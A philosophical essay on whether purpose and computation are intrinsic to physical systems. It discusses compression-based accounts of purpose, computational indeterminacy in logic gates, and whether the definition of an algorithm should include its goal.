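A delivery van that leaves a depot, visits 100 customers and returns can visit them in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ different orders, so identifying one order from a list takes about 525 bits. If the route is the shortest one and the recipient already knows the map, the words "the shortest route" can replace that number. They take 144 bits, at 8 bits for each of the 18 characters, plus one more bit for the direction. A random route would almost certainly have no such short description.

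In the dialogue, Petersen imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps, and asks whether the pieces are supposed to fit together. Wentworth answers that they are not while they lie scattered among the world's other driftwood, but that the pile has this purpose once Petersen has gathered it. Petersen objects that the purpose then comes from his intention in gathering the pieces, not from the wood. Wentworth replies that the purpose still belongs to the wood, but to the pile as a whole rather than to each piece.

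Petersen then supposes that the same pieces wash up in a loose pile by chance, with no collector. Wentworth says that anyone who thinks a purpose lies in the thing itself has to give this pile the same purpose, since it looks just like something that somebody optimised. In the next variation, the pieces lie farther and farther apart. A single pile of perfectly fitting pieces is far more likely to come from a collector than from the sea, but this difference in likelihood shrinks as the pieces spread out, until they look like any other driftwood. Their purpose fades gradually, just as the program that mentions fitting together saves fewer and fewer bits until it saves none.

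Petersen also points out that things without purposes can have short descriptions. The laws of physics and the starting conditions of the universe might generate a rock more compactly than a list of its atoms would. Physics even offers an objective of sorts, because physicists can state many of its laws as minimising a quantity called action. Wentworth replies that one should measure what a description adds to what one already knows. Given physics, a further objective shortens the description of the driftwood pile, but presumably not that of a rock.

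His most practical example is a neural network trained to play Go. Listing all its parameters would probably take more space than describing the network's size, how training scored its play, and whatever remains of the random numbers that training started with. That remainder is still large, but it is purely random, so attributing a further purpose to the network would not shorten it.

Kumar worried that a measure like this might be too objective. The purpose of a hammer seems only partly ambiguous, and he suspected that counting bits would miss both the ambiguity and its limits. One reply, which he and Petersen reached independently, is that several programs with different objectives may be about equally short. The ambiguity would then remain as a choice between them, much as Dennett would have expected.

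The frog seems to be such a case. The descriptions "catch flies, using an eye that cannot tell them from pellets" and "catch small dark things that move" would produce nearly the same frog. The first has a more specific objective but needs an extra constraint to explain the frog's mistakes. Without that constraint, as in the second, catching a pellet counts as a success.

The choice of data also seems to matter in the hammer example. If the data are the hammer's shape and weight, the description "a good tool for driving nails by hand" helps a lot in generating a steel head on a handle. "Something that holds a door open" does not, because a brick could also hold a door open. If the data are where the hammer has been every day for a year, the doorstop description is much better. Kumar says that the hammer always had the purpose of holding doors, since it could always do so. On the compression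 account, that ability is not enough, because knowing about it gives almost no information about how the hammer looks.

Wentworth replied that the result depends on background knowledge. An objective takes few bits to state if the observer already has a short name for it. He also suggests that the program might choose from among the high-scoring options, since optimisation in practice tends to stop short of the best possible result. Suppose the van's route is only among the shortest billionth of all possible routes. Knowing this saves about 30 bits, which is less than the 144 bits needed to state the phrase. But if two people who plan routes for a living have an 8-bit code for "short route", the description saves more bits than it uses. For them, optimising for distance would be a good model of the route, though it might not be for a stranger.

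Kumar liked this answer. It allows observers to differ, but how much an objective shortens the description is not a matter of opinion once an observer's knowledge is specified. Petersen described the result as less objective than a deep fact about the thing, but more objective than a purpose that exists whenever somebody thinks it does. No general method can find the shortest program for every description, so in practice people can usually compare only the programs they have thought of.

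Petersen was still unsure whether the proposal captured the sense in which a heart is *supposed* to pump, which he had wanted from the start. Modelling the heart as the product of optimisation only describes it. Kumar suggested that people add the "supposed to" themselves, because they want things that work for them to keep working. Wentworth warned against reading too much into words like "should", since the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus presumably has the purpose of getting into cells, and nobody thinks it ought to succeed.

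Compression may at least account for the leaking valve. "A good pump, except that one valve does not close" is probably much shorter than a description of the same heart that doesn't mention pumping. The shorter description contains both a standard and a departure from it, even if the heart has never pumped well.

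## One physical process, several computations

The frog's snap fits several descriptions of what it is for. Similarly, one pattern of voltages in an electronic part can fit more than one input-output function, even before anyone asks what the part is for. Philosophers call this *computational indeterminacy*. Its weak form, that one physical process can satisfy several computational descriptions, is established by simple examples. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, add that no fact settles which of the input-output functions the system is actually computing. This stronger claim is harder to defend, because something besides the voltages might settle the matter.

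### Swapping the labels

Suppose two doors each have a sensor that gives a high voltage when the door is shut and a low voltage when it is open. Both sensors feed an electronic gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
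| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If high voltage means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. A guard can use it as an AND gate to check whether both doors are shut or, taking a low voltage as "yes", as an OR gate to check whether any door is open. Fresco and Miłkowski, in *Mechanistic computational individuation without biting the bullet*, likewise note that the part engineers usually call an AND gate can just as well compute OR.

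The same thing happens with larger pieces of data. Williams (2024), in *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*, describes a change to six rows of bits that people could understand in four ways:

| Bits before | Bits after | As numbers | As letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000001 | 1100001 | 65 → 97 | A → a |
| 1010001 | 1110001 | 81 → 113 | Q → q |
| 1001001 | 1101001 | 73 → 105 | I → i |
| 1000101 | 1100101 | 69 → 101 | E → e |
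| 1000011 | 1100011 | 67 → 99 | C → c |
| 1000001 | 1100001 | 65 → 97 | A → a |

The computer has either added 32 to each number or changed six letters to lower case. If every 1 is a black dot and every 0 a white one, the rows also form a picture of a capital N, and the change thickens its left stroke. A programmer could also treat each bit as the answer to a yes-or-no question, in which case the computer has changed one answer to "yes" in every row.

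The philosopher Michael Rescorla gives an example in which reading the same numerals in a different base turns a right answer into a wrong one. A program uses Euclid's procedure to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers written in base 10. Given 115 and 20, it gets the remainders 15, 5 and 0, so it correctly reports 5. Another community runs the same program but writes numbers in base 13, where 115 means 169 + 13 + 5 = 187 and 20 means 2 × 13 = 26. The program still reports 5, but the greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 is 1. The program goes wrong at the first step. Dividing 187 by 26 leaves 5, but the program writes 15, which means 18 in base 13.

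Rescorla concludes that whether a machine carries out Euclid's procedure depends partly on what its numerals represent. A critic could reply that the machine does the same thing to numerals in both communities, and that the result happens to be a greatest common divisor only when the numerals are read in base 10. Rescorla and this critic would agree about every mark the machine prints, but disagree about whether "Euclid's procedure" refers to an operation on marks or on numbers.

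### Regrouping the voltages

In these examples, everybody sorts the physical states the same way and disagrees only about what the states stand for. But people can also sort the states differently. A memory cell in a computer almost never sits at exactly 0 volts or 1 volt, so engineers choose a threshold. In Williams's example, the cell counts as 1 at 0.5 volts or more. If someone moved the threshold to 0.25 volts, a cell at 0.3 volts would count as 1 instead of 0, even though its voltage stayed the same.

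Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, gives a clearer example using a device with three voltage ranges: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The table shows its output for each pair of inputs.

| | Input 2 high | Input 2 medium | Input 2 low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1 high** | high | medium | medium |
| **Input 1 medium** | medium | medium | medium |
| **Input 1 low** | medium | medium | low |

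If low and medium both count as 0 and high counts as 1, the device computes AND. If low counts as 0 and both medium and high count as 1, it computes OR. The two labelings differ only in the value they assign to medium. For example, when one input is high and the other is low, the output is medium, which counts as 0 under the first labeling, as AND requires, and as 1 under the second, as OR requires.

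A second device gives a low output when both inputs are low, a high output when exactly one is high, and a medium output when both are high. If low is read as 0 and high as 1, the device computes XOR (1 when exactly one input is 1) when medium is read as 0, and OR when medium is read as 1. Renaming the 0s and 1s can't turn XOR into OR, because XOR gives each value in two of the four cases, while OR gives 1 in three cases and 0 in one.

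Shagrir then feeds the two devices the same inputs. If medium counts as 0, the pair adds binary digits, following a design by the philosopher Ned Block. The first device gives the left digit of the sum and the second gives the right. If medium counts as 1, both devices are OR gates.

| Inputs | First device | Second device | Medium as 0 | Medium as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | medium | 1 + 1 = 10 (binary for 2) | 1 and 1 |
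| high, low | medium | high | 1 + 0 = 01 | 1 and 1 |
| low, low | low | low | 0 + 0 = 00 | 0 and 0 |

Shagrir reports that Fresco, Copeland and Wolf proved that once a circuit contains five or more gates of this kind, such differences are extremely unlikely to cancel out and give both groupings the same input-output function. In their paper, also called *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, they conclude that a system's dynamics determine what it computes only in special cases.

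*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, 2022) argues that philosophers had been treating two problems as one. The first, grouping ambiguity, concerns which physical states count as the same computational state, and the second, labelling ambiguity, concerns what the computational states stand for once they are grouped. The door gate, the six rows of bits and the base-13 numerals are cases of labelling ambiguity. So is the program that plays both noughts and crosses and the number game, because its stored numbers are the same in both games.

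### Could a rock run a word processor?

Hilary Putnam went further, arguing in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every finite automaton, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. For example, an automaton might alternate between two states, A and B. A rock sitting in the sun for four seconds is in a slightly different physical state each second (r1, r2, r3 and r4) because its temperature and molecules keep changing. If A is defined as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through A, B, A and B, as the automaton requires. John Searle similarly claimed that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern in them matches a word-processing program.

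If this were right, saying that a brain or a chip computes something would give almost no information about it, since the rock would compute the same thing. David Chalmers replied that Putnam's match covers only what the rock happened to do. A system carries out an automaton only if it also *would have* moved to the right state from a different starting state. Putnam's labels cover only four physical states of the rock, so they guarantee nothing about a rock that starts slightly warmer. The door gate's output, by contrast, would have been low if either door had been open.

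Chalmers found this requirement too weak, because an object with a reliable internal clock and one part that can be set to different positions could meet it for any automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore also required that the automaton's states have separate parts, as the contents of a computer's memory do, and that distinct parts of the object match them and affect one another in the right way. A rock is very unlikely to have parts that interact like those of a word processor.

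Ma and Kanai (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* that a single sequence of events can fit many programs, but a description of a working mechanism has to get all of its possible sequences right. This is why the argument about the rock fails while Shagrir's example holds. His device responds correctly to every combination of inputs under either grouping, and each grouping puts neighbouring voltages together. He claims only that some systems implement more than one automaton, not that every system implements all of them.

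Even with a demand for correct responses, the number of computations can be infinite. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, prove this for systems that can run any program. They use the term *decoding map* for a rule that matches a system's physical states with the states of an abstract computer. In simplified notation, let s(p, x) be the starting state that encodes program p with input x, and let e(y) be the state that encodes output y. Write p(x) for the output of p when it runs on x and stops. The proof then goes as follows:

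1. Suppose that whenever the system starts in s(p, x), the first output state it reaches is e(p(x)).
2. Choose any program q and consider only the starting states s(q, x). Decode each of them as the input x alone.
3. The system now goes from x to q(x), so under this decoding map it computes q.
4. There are infinitely many programs to choose as q, so there are infinitely many computations.

A pocket calculator illustrates the same argument on a small scale. Someone who always presses "× 2" after entering a number can treat it as a doubling machine, and someone who always presses "+ 1" can treat it as a counter. Having several computations in one device is less worrying here than in Putnam's argument, because the calculator actually responds to each input as required. Wolpert and Korbel's proof also ignores the steps between the starting state and the output state, though they say that with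 more work they can extend it to a stricter definition that compares those steps.

Wolpert and Korbel divide computers into those that somebody constructed and those that nobody did. A laptop's engineers choose its decoding map in advance, while a scientist who studies a brain, a cell or an ant colony has to infer or impose one. They also mention some cases in between, such as a turbulent flow that someone has altered to make it compute, or an alien computer that comes with a manual. For systems without a manual, they aim to identify every computation the system carries out. They consider it a badly posed question which of these is "the" computation.

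### Four ways to choose

Many philosophers do want to pick out one computation, or at least to say why scientists so often do. Shagrir argues that what a system's states represent, which philosophers call their *content*, does part of this work:

1. A physical system can carry out several automata at once.
2. In classifying a system by what it computes, people may take one of these automata into account in one context and a different one in another.
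3. So something besides the physical process must determine which automaton counts.
4. That something is, at least partly, the content of the system's states.

Suppose the three-range device is part of a machine that sorts fruit. If low and medium both represent apples and high represents oranges, low and medium are grouped together, and the device computes AND if we label orange 1. If medium comes to represent oranges instead, the device computes OR. But if low and medium represented green and high represented red, the grouping would be the same as in the first case, and so would the computation. Content of this kind does not remove labelling ambiguity, because nothing about oranges makes them a 1 rather than a 0. Shagrir considers this a minor problem, because he thinks new content changes the computation only when it changes how the states are grouped.

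Frances Egan disagrees about the role of content. She regards it as a gloss, an informal explanation that accompanies a computational theory without being part of it. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she writes that if Shagrir is right that content determines what a system computes, then on her view the description of the computation is partly a gloss too.

Piccinini accepts that something outside the device has to determine whether it computes AND or OR, but he rejects step 4. He thinks the surrounding task is enough to determine this, without considering what the voltages represent. If the device's output drives a mechanical arm that moves only when the output is high, then low and medium outputs have the same effect and the device computes AND.

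Shagrir replies that the ambiguity can spread to the arm. A medium output may produce a medium movement, and somebody then has to decide whether that counts as moving, which is the original choice between AND and OR again. Checking which movements reach an apple may not settle the matter, because medium movements might reach small apples. Shagrir claims only that nobody has shown where this stops, not that it must go on forever. His own proposal has a similar gap, since a theory of content still has to explain why a medium voltage represents an orange. For a laptop, he can appeal to its designers or users, but that does not help with a brain.

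Shagrir also imagines a device in which content and task conflict. Medium and high outputs represent oranges, but the arm moves only for a high output. A scientist who wants to explain how the device tells apples from oranges needs the OR grouping, though Shagrir grants that the AND grouping might explain why the arm moves. He concludes that content matters to the computation, at least when scientists want to explain what a system represents. But the example is equally good evidence that the device computes both OR and AND, and that the choice between them depends on what the scientist wants to explain.

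Piccinini and Dimitri Coelho Mollo also require that a computer have the purpose of computing. This helps to exclude rocks and stomachs. It could also settle which of two groupings is correct, if the device is there because of one of them, and Fresco et al. extend the approach to do this in *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation*. How well this works depends on the theory of purpose. If a device's history determines its purpose, the frog's problem returns. If the two inputs have always been high together or low together, the device has never produced a medium voltage. Its past behaviour then fits AND and OR equally well, so selection could not have favoured one over the other.

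The last proposal is to reject step 2 and not choose between AND and OR. Joe Dewhurst identifies the computation with the physical table of high, medium and low voltages. On this view, a device with slightly different voltages, or one that runs on water pressure, would compute something else. Coelho Mollo avoids this problem by replacing the voltages with three classes, A, B and C, which any physical quantity could realise. In his view, the device always has this three-class structure, and people add the descriptions AND and OR for their own reasons.

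Shagrir objects that this makes too few devices equivalent. Suppose a factory makes fruit sensors that all work by computing AND, and an engineer discovers that some have a third stable voltage range. Most people would still say that all the sensors compute the same thing, but Coelho Mollo has to deny this. He accepts this consequence, since a three-range device can do more. Dewhurst suggests that experts could decide which properties are relevant when comparing two sensors. But if the experts ignore the third range because it plays no part in sorting fruit, they have chosen AND over the full table, which is what step 2 says people do.

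Ma and Kanai, writing about consciousness, also look for structure that does not depend on labels. They argue that if consciousness is a kind of computation, it must depend on properties that stay the same under relabelling, as a triangle's angles do when someone renames the axes of the graph. They also require these properties to show up in how the system responds to interventions. In the door gate, one of the two output values appears only when both inputs have that value, however the values are labelled. AND and OR are two names for this structure, so the labelling ambiguity disappears.

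Grouping ambiguity is harder to remove, because moving the medium range from one group to the other changes more than the names. Ma and Kanai hope that a system's own dynamics can identify the right grain, and one measure they mention is *effective information*. It measures how well a system's next state reveals which earlier state the system was set to. For a gate that always gives the same output for the same inputs, with every combination of inputs equally likely, it equals the average information in the output. For the three-range device, it is 0.99 bits if the ranges are kept separate and 0.81 bits under either the AND or the OR grouping. The measure therefore supports Coelho Mollo's preference for the full table but does not distinguish between AND and OR.

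Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, doubt that any account of this kind can do without an observer, because somebody still has to decide how to group the physical states, where the system ends, and how to match the states with a computation. The calculation for the three-range device partly supports them, since it began with a decision to measure three wires and divide their voltages into three ranges. Ma and Kanai concede that scientists make such choices, but reply that experiments can show that a choice is bad. The choice to measure a room's temperature, for example, does not determine the reading.

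In practice, scientists may not need a general rule for choosing among computational descriptions. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that researchers can single out one description by the same means they use to confirm physical hypotheses. Their claim is about which description is reasonable to accept, so it can be true even if the physical process itself is consistent with several.

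### Materials that compute two things at once

Some engineers want one piece of material to carry out two computations whose results are both used. In *Universal Mechanical Polycomputation in Granular Matter*, Parsa, Witthaus and colleagues simulated a sheet of 30 round grains packed together. Two grains served as inputs, where shaking a grain meant 1 and leaving it still meant 0. A third grain vibrated constantly to supply power, and a fourth was the output.

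Parsa and colleagues wanted the sheet to compute NAND, which gives 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build every other logical operation from NAND gates. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps the better ones. The algorithm could change each grain's stiffness and move the input grains. After 500 generations, the best designs worked well at 10 vibrations a second (10 Hz).

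The researchers then used the algorithm to search for a sheet that computed NAND at 10 Hz and 20 Hz at the same time. One grain can vibrate at both frequencies at once, just as a loudspeaker can play two notes. If both inputs are 1 at 10 Hz but only one is 1 at 20 Hz, the output grain should barely vibrate at 10 Hz, which represents 0, and vibrate strongly at 20 Hz, which represents 1. The best compromise worked only moderately well at both frequencies, and the grains were simulated.

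Other materials combine different operations. Parsa and colleagues mention earlier work on a granular material that computes AND at one frequency and XOR at another, which together add two binary digits. *Broadband reconfigurable logic gates in phonon waveguides* (2016) describes a device that carries and combines mechanical vibrations. When the same random signals were sent in at two sets of frequencies, the device computed AND at 3.618 MHz and OR at 6.610 MHz. In *Thermoelastic wave-based logic for mechanically cognitive materials* (2025), by contrast, one mechanical gate can perform OR, AND, XOR, NOR or NAND depending on how a network of sensors is tuned. This gate is adjustable rather than ambiguous, because tuning the sensors changes the equipment.

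If one engineer uses the granular sheet's 10 Hz results and another uses its 20 Hz results, the sheet can count as computing two things under all four proposals. The vibrations at each frequency have their own content and contribute to their own task. The algorithm selected the sheet for both, and each response is a pattern that anyone could confirm by shaking the input grains.

The proposals disagree about whether results that nobody uses count as computations. Parsa and colleagues examined a sheet that the algorithm had selected only for NAND at 10 Hz, and also found traces of NAND at 7, 18 and 35 Hz. Each of the five best sheets also had a grain that computed NAND much better than the official output grain. Nobody used the responses at these extra frequencies and better grains, they served no task, and the algorithm had not selected the sheets for them. According to the content, task and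 purpose proposals, these responses were therefore not computations, or at least not of NAND, whereas the structural proposal counts them as computations of NAND to the extent that they fitted it.

The structural answer would be more helpful to an engineer looking for new uses for the sheet, because attaching a sensor to the better grain would reveal a pattern that was already there. But the structural answer gives no reason to call the moderate response at 20 Hz a *poor* NAND gate rather than a perfect example of whatever it does. That judgment requires a specification, a user or a purpose.

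Using both frequencies does not remove the labelling ambiguity either. If a still grain meant 1 and a shaking grain meant 0, each NAND gate would become a NOR gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 0. Someone could also object that the sheet contains two processes, since the amounts of vibration at 10 Hz and 20 Hz are separate physical quantities, much as a telephone cable carrying two calls is usually thought to carry two separate signals.

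Shagrir's device avoids this objection if somebody connects its output to two lamps, one that lights above 6.5 volts and another that lights above 3.5 volts. The first lamp shows the result of AND and the second shows the result of OR. With one input high and the other low, the output is about 5 volts, so the first lamp stays dark and the second lights. A medium output therefore has no single meaning, because it represents 0 for the first lamp and 1 for the second. Each lamp also provides its own task, and whoever installed them gave the device two purposes. The full table of three ranges predicts what both lamps will do.

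## Whether computation can be defined by operations alone

Since the full table for Shagrir's device predicts both lamps whatever they are for, it is tempting to define computation by its steps and to treat goals as a separate matter. The choice is between Rapaport's two forms, "Do P" and "In order to accomplish goal G, do P". His own summary of the textbook definitions puts the goal in brackets. Slightly simplified, an algorithm for a person or machine E [to accomplish goal G] is:

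- a finite set of instructions that E can follow without ambiguity, each in a finite time,
- which comes to an end,
- [with G accomplished].

### What counts as a step

"Do P" needs a definition of a step, because otherwise "solve the problem" could count as a single step. Alan Turing gave one in 1936 by breaking down what a clerk does when calculating on paper. His imaginary machine works on a tape of cells. At each step it reads one cell, can change the symbol there, can move to a neighbouring cell, and then looks up its next instruction in a fixed table.

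None of these steps mentions numbers. Christopher Peacocke gives the example of a machine that adds a copy of its input to the end, so that three strokes become six. Textbooks match strokes with numbers in different ways, and Rescorla points out that the machine computes something different under each:

| What the strokes stand for | Three strokes in | Six strokes out | Input-output function |
|---|---|---|---|
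| n strokes mean n | 3 | 6 | 2n |
| n + 1 strokes mean n | 2 | 5 | 2n + 1 |
| n + 1 strokes mean n in the input, n strokes mean n in the output | 2 | 6 | 2n + 2 |

Rapaport thinks that someone who found this machine in a desert would do best to describe it as adding a copy. If "Do P" is the right form, that description is complete, and the rows of the table are labels, like AND and OR for the door gate.

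Turing's steps are too small to describe most procedures well. His machine may have to creep back and forth along the tape many times to imitate one step of an ordinary algorithm. It also works only on symbols. As Gurevich (2011), in *What is an algorithm?*, notes, people have applied the subtraction version of Euclid's procedure to the lengths of lines, and nobody can put an arbitrary length on a tape. Eleven years earlier, Gurevich, in *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, had proposed three axioms that avoid both problems:

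- *Sequential time.* The algorithm has a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a rule that leads from each state to the next.
- *Abstract state.* Each state is a collection of objects with operations on them. Only the relations between the objects matter, not what the objects are.
- *Bounded exploration.* A fixed, finite list of things to look up determines every change, however large the state is.

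In Euclid's procedure by division, the states are pairs of numbers. The rule takes (48, 18) to (18, 12), then (12, 6), then (6, 0), where it stops. Each change depends only on the two numbers, their remainder, and whether the second number is 0. Gurevich, however, excludes a procedure that checks in a single step whether a network has any unconnected points, because the network could be any size. According to *Exact Exploration* (2024), all models of effective step-by-step computation and idealised compass-and-straightedge constructions satisfy the axioms.

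The axioms do not include a goal. Gurevich counts two algorithms as equivalent if they have the same states, the same starting states and the same rule. His only criterion for the end of a run is that the rule leaves the state unchanged, and he deliberately does not address which endings are intended and which are errors. A program reaches such a state whether it stops with the right answer or stops because it has run out of memory.

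Gurevich does not claim that axioms can cover every algorithm. He compares the idea of an algorithm to that of a number, which mathematicians have extended from counting numbers to fractions, real numbers and other kinds. Analogue procedures, for example, fall outside his axioms. So "Do P" has a precise version for step-by-step procedures, but not for everything people call computing.

### Adding a goal and conditions of use

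In *What an Algorithm Is* (2016), Robin Hill starts from the algorithms that programmers know by name. She defines an algorithm as an abstract, finite structure of instructions that can be followed without judgment. Her definition also includes a goal and the preconditions that must hold for the algorithm to reach that goal.

Binary search shows why the preconditions matter. To find a number in an ordered list, one compares it with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. Suppose the list is 5, 8, 2, 9, 3 and somebody is looking for 8. The middle entry is 2, so they discard the 5 and the 8. They followed every instruction correctly, but they will never find the 8 because the list was not in order.

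Hill accepts that one algorithm can perform several tasks, since sorting entries by a value that some of them share also groups those entries. Her definition is therefore compatible with the one-to-many relation, but she then has to decide whether sorting and grouping are one algorithm with two goals or two algorithms.

In a blog post, Hill adds an argument from grammar. A Turing machine, as mathematicians define it, is a list of components that "just sits there", whereas an algorithm is a set of instructions for somebody to follow. She quotes Kant's remark that every science has a practical part, made up of problems that state a possible end and imperatives for attaining it, and asks what an algorithm could be if not a direction for attaining an end. But "Do P" is also an imperative, and it states no end. A driving instructor who says "turn left" has given an instruction even if the learner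 doesn't know where they are going. The grammar supports the view that algorithms are commands, but it does not show that every command must state its goal.

### The argument from reuse

The drummer who plays the tresillo and the engineer who times a particle accelerator can follow the same procedure. A defender of "Do P" can turn such cases into an argument:

1. One procedure can serve several goals.
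2. When somebody uses it for a new goal, its steps, its running time and its input-output function stay the same.
3. Whatever can change while all of these stay the same is not part of what the procedure is.
4. So the goal is not part of what the procedure is.
5. To compute is to carry out a procedure of the right kind, so a definition of computation need not mention goals.

The cases of reuse establish the first premise, which is one half of the many-to-many relation. The second premise is true if we describe the inputs and outputs as marks or voltages. It can be false if we describe them as numbers, because a new user may label them differently, as with the strokes.

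The two sides disagree about the third premise, and the many-to-many relation does not support it. A perfect forgery has the same paper, ink and size as a real banknote, but its origin means that it is not money. Someone who thinks an algorithm includes its goal can likewise say that its steps, running time and outputs are only part of what it is.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a shopkeeper has good reason to care where a banknote came from, but a mathematician proving that merge sort needs at most n log₂ n comparisons has no reason to ask what the list is for. As Rapaport says, the mathematical theory of computation studies algorithms without their goals. The third premise is therefore reasonable for procedures as that theory treats them, but the argument requires a broader claim.

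There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5. The cases of reuse show that a procedure needs no *particular* goal, but not that it can do without any goal. Similarly, being able to post a letter to any address does not mean that one can post it without an address. To close the gap, a defender of "Do P" needs an example of computing with no goal at all.

Rapaport borrows a promising one from Brian Hayes. An ant colony gathers its dead in one place, and one could write the instruction as "to create an ant graveyard, gather all your dead in one place". Each ant needs only two rules:

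- If you see a dead ant and are not carrying one, pick it up.
- If you see a dead ant and are carrying one, put yours down near it.

An ant can follow these rules without planning anything or having any idea of a graveyard, but on the selection theory of purpose, gathering the dead may still be what the rules are for. A better example is a program that somebody wrote by rolling dice. If it runs for an hour and prints a number, few people would deny that the computer computed something. One could reply that whoever ran it had a goal, if only to see what happened. But if idle curiosity counts as a goal, requiring one excludes very little.

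### The argument from error

Turner's example of a program for greatest common divisors uses Euclid's procedure by division and prints the last number it divided by. For 48 and 18, the last division is 12 by 6, so it prints 6. Suppose a programmer copies it with a mistake, and her version prints the number that it divided instead, which is 12. Her program follows its own instructions perfectly, so it is hard to say from the instructions alone what she got wrong. The case against "Do P" starts from this difficulty:

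1. A procedure can be wrong only relative to a specification.
2. The steps of a procedure do not include a specification.
3. Being able to go wrong is part of what people mean by computing.
4. So a definition that mentions only the steps leaves out part of what computing is.

Turner (2020) explains in *Computational Intention* that a mathematical definition becomes a specification when somebody gives it authority over a program, so that any mismatch between the two is treated as an error in the program. For example, defining the greatest common divisor of x and y as the largest number that divides both is, by itself, only mathematics.

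The same statement can also be a theory. Turner imagines somebody who finds the program on a piece of paper, doesn't understand the programming language, runs it on various numbers and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. If that person had found the faulty copy, they would soon have seen it print 12 for 48 and 18 and given up the guess, whereas the programmer would keep the definition and correct the program. The statement and the steps are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether the statement or the program has to change.

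A computer with a faulty chip goes wrong relative to its own program only if something makes the program's steps a standard for the chip, which the steps can't do by themselves. Turner's distinction between specifications and descriptions applies here as well. An engineer can treat an abstract machine as the specification of a physical one and reject a chip that behaves differently. She can also treat it as a description of the chip and revise it when the two differ, in which case the faulty chip does nothing wrong. Turner thinks only an agent can make the steps a standard, though a selection theorist could say that a history of success sets the standard for a heart.

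The many-to-many relation supports the second premise. The accountant's new sorting routine met its makers' specification but not hers, which would be impossible if the steps themselves determined which specification to judge them by. The relation doesn't bear on the third premise, because even if every procedure had exactly one goal, that would still leave open whether the definition of computing should include the possibility of error.

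One reason to think that a definition of computation must mention goals is that computers can make mistakes, whereas things that merely obey the laws of physics cannot. A planet cannot get its orbit wrong, which may be why people hesitate to say that the solar system computes its own motion. But a person can walk to the wrong house, and a definition of walking need not mention destinations. "Adding" and "sorting" are different because they name a result as well as an activity, so somebody who gets the wrong total has added incorrectly. The possibility of error therefore seems to show that definitions of adding and sorting must mention goals. This is less clear for computing in general, which may be more like walking.

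Even if all three premises are true, they show the need for a specification, not a goal. The person who typed 45 instead of 48 got an answer that was correct according to the specification but failed to reduce the fraction. Turner describes how software developers turn a goal into a specification. They begin with a theory of what their clients want and revise it after interviews and focus groups. Once the theory is stable, they treat it as a specification, and after that any mismatch between it and the software counts against the software. If the developers misunderstood their clients, the software can meet the specification and still be useless to the clients.

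### The sauce, the robot and the spreadsheet

Cleland's cook, who mixes eggs and oil on the Moon, succeeds if the instruction is "Do P" and fails if it is "to make hollandaise sauce, do P". Hill's preconditions allow a third verdict, that the cook has used the recipe where it does not apply. This holds if the recipe is for making sauce on Earth, and the mistake is then like using binary search on an unsorted list.

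Stuart Shapiro, a colleague of Rapaport's, recommends including everything relevant in the statement of the goal and writing it into the program as preconditions and postconditions. A programmer can then try to prove that if the preconditions hold at the start, the postconditions will hold at the end. Rapaport mentions two other solutions. One is to give separate instructions for each place, as makers of cake mix reportedly do for high-altitude Denver. The other is to tell the cook to mix until the sauce forms. On the Moon, the cook would mix forever because the sauce would never form, and a robot cook would need a sensor to recognise the sauce.

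The recipe is an awkward test of a definition of computation because eggs and oil behave differently on the Moon, while Euclid's steps would still give 6 there. Someone who thinks computing is only the manipulation of symbols can say that the cook's instructions worked and the sauce failed because of the chemistry. Cleland would disagree, since she thinks the sauce is part of what the procedure is about.

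Rapaport watched a demonstration of a program that told a robot to move blocks. One block was out of position and the robot failed to pick it up, but the program went on giving instructions as if the robot were holding it. (In a later version of the paper, Rapaport writes that the robot picked up the block and then dropped it.) Whether the program was correct depends on what its specification covers. The program was correct if the specification covers only the commands to the arm, but not if it requires one block to end up on top of another.

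Similarly, James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a programmer may be able to prove that a program will carry out an instruction to ring a bell, but not that the bell will ring, because a wire might be broken. Brian Cantwell Smith attributed the problem to the program's model of the world, which always leaves something out. The robot's program was written as if every action succeeded. A touch sensor and a routine for dropped blocks would have helped, but adding them changes P, and the designer's reason for the change comes from outside P. The robot is therefore good evidence that people need a standard besides the steps. But both possible standards are specifications, and one can state either without knowing what the demonstrators hoped to achieve.

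The spreadsheet case is about who has to have the goal. When Rapaport first taught a computing course for students who were afraid of computers, he had never used a spreadsheet. His teaching assistant told him to enter a number in each of two cells, then type an equals sign in a third cell and click on the first two. He did so without realising that he was adding.

It seems that a person can compute a sum by following steps without having that goal. Otherwise, there would have been no addition until the assistant explained, even though the total was already in the third cell. It is more plausible that somebody else's goal is enough, such as the assistant's or the spreadsheet designers'. But then a definition that includes a goal doesn't describe the person or machine that does the computing.

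Rescorla suggests a weaker requirement, that a person who manipulates symbols is calculating with numbers only if they could, in principle, work out which numbers the symbols stand for. Rapaport could have done that, but a spreadsheet could not. Rapaport rejects the requirement because he thinks Turing showed that following the steps blindly is enough. He also recalls wishing that the assistant had told him beforehand what he was doing. This supports Hill's point that users need to know the goal, but a good explanation for users can include things that a definition leaves out.

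### Attempts to keep both

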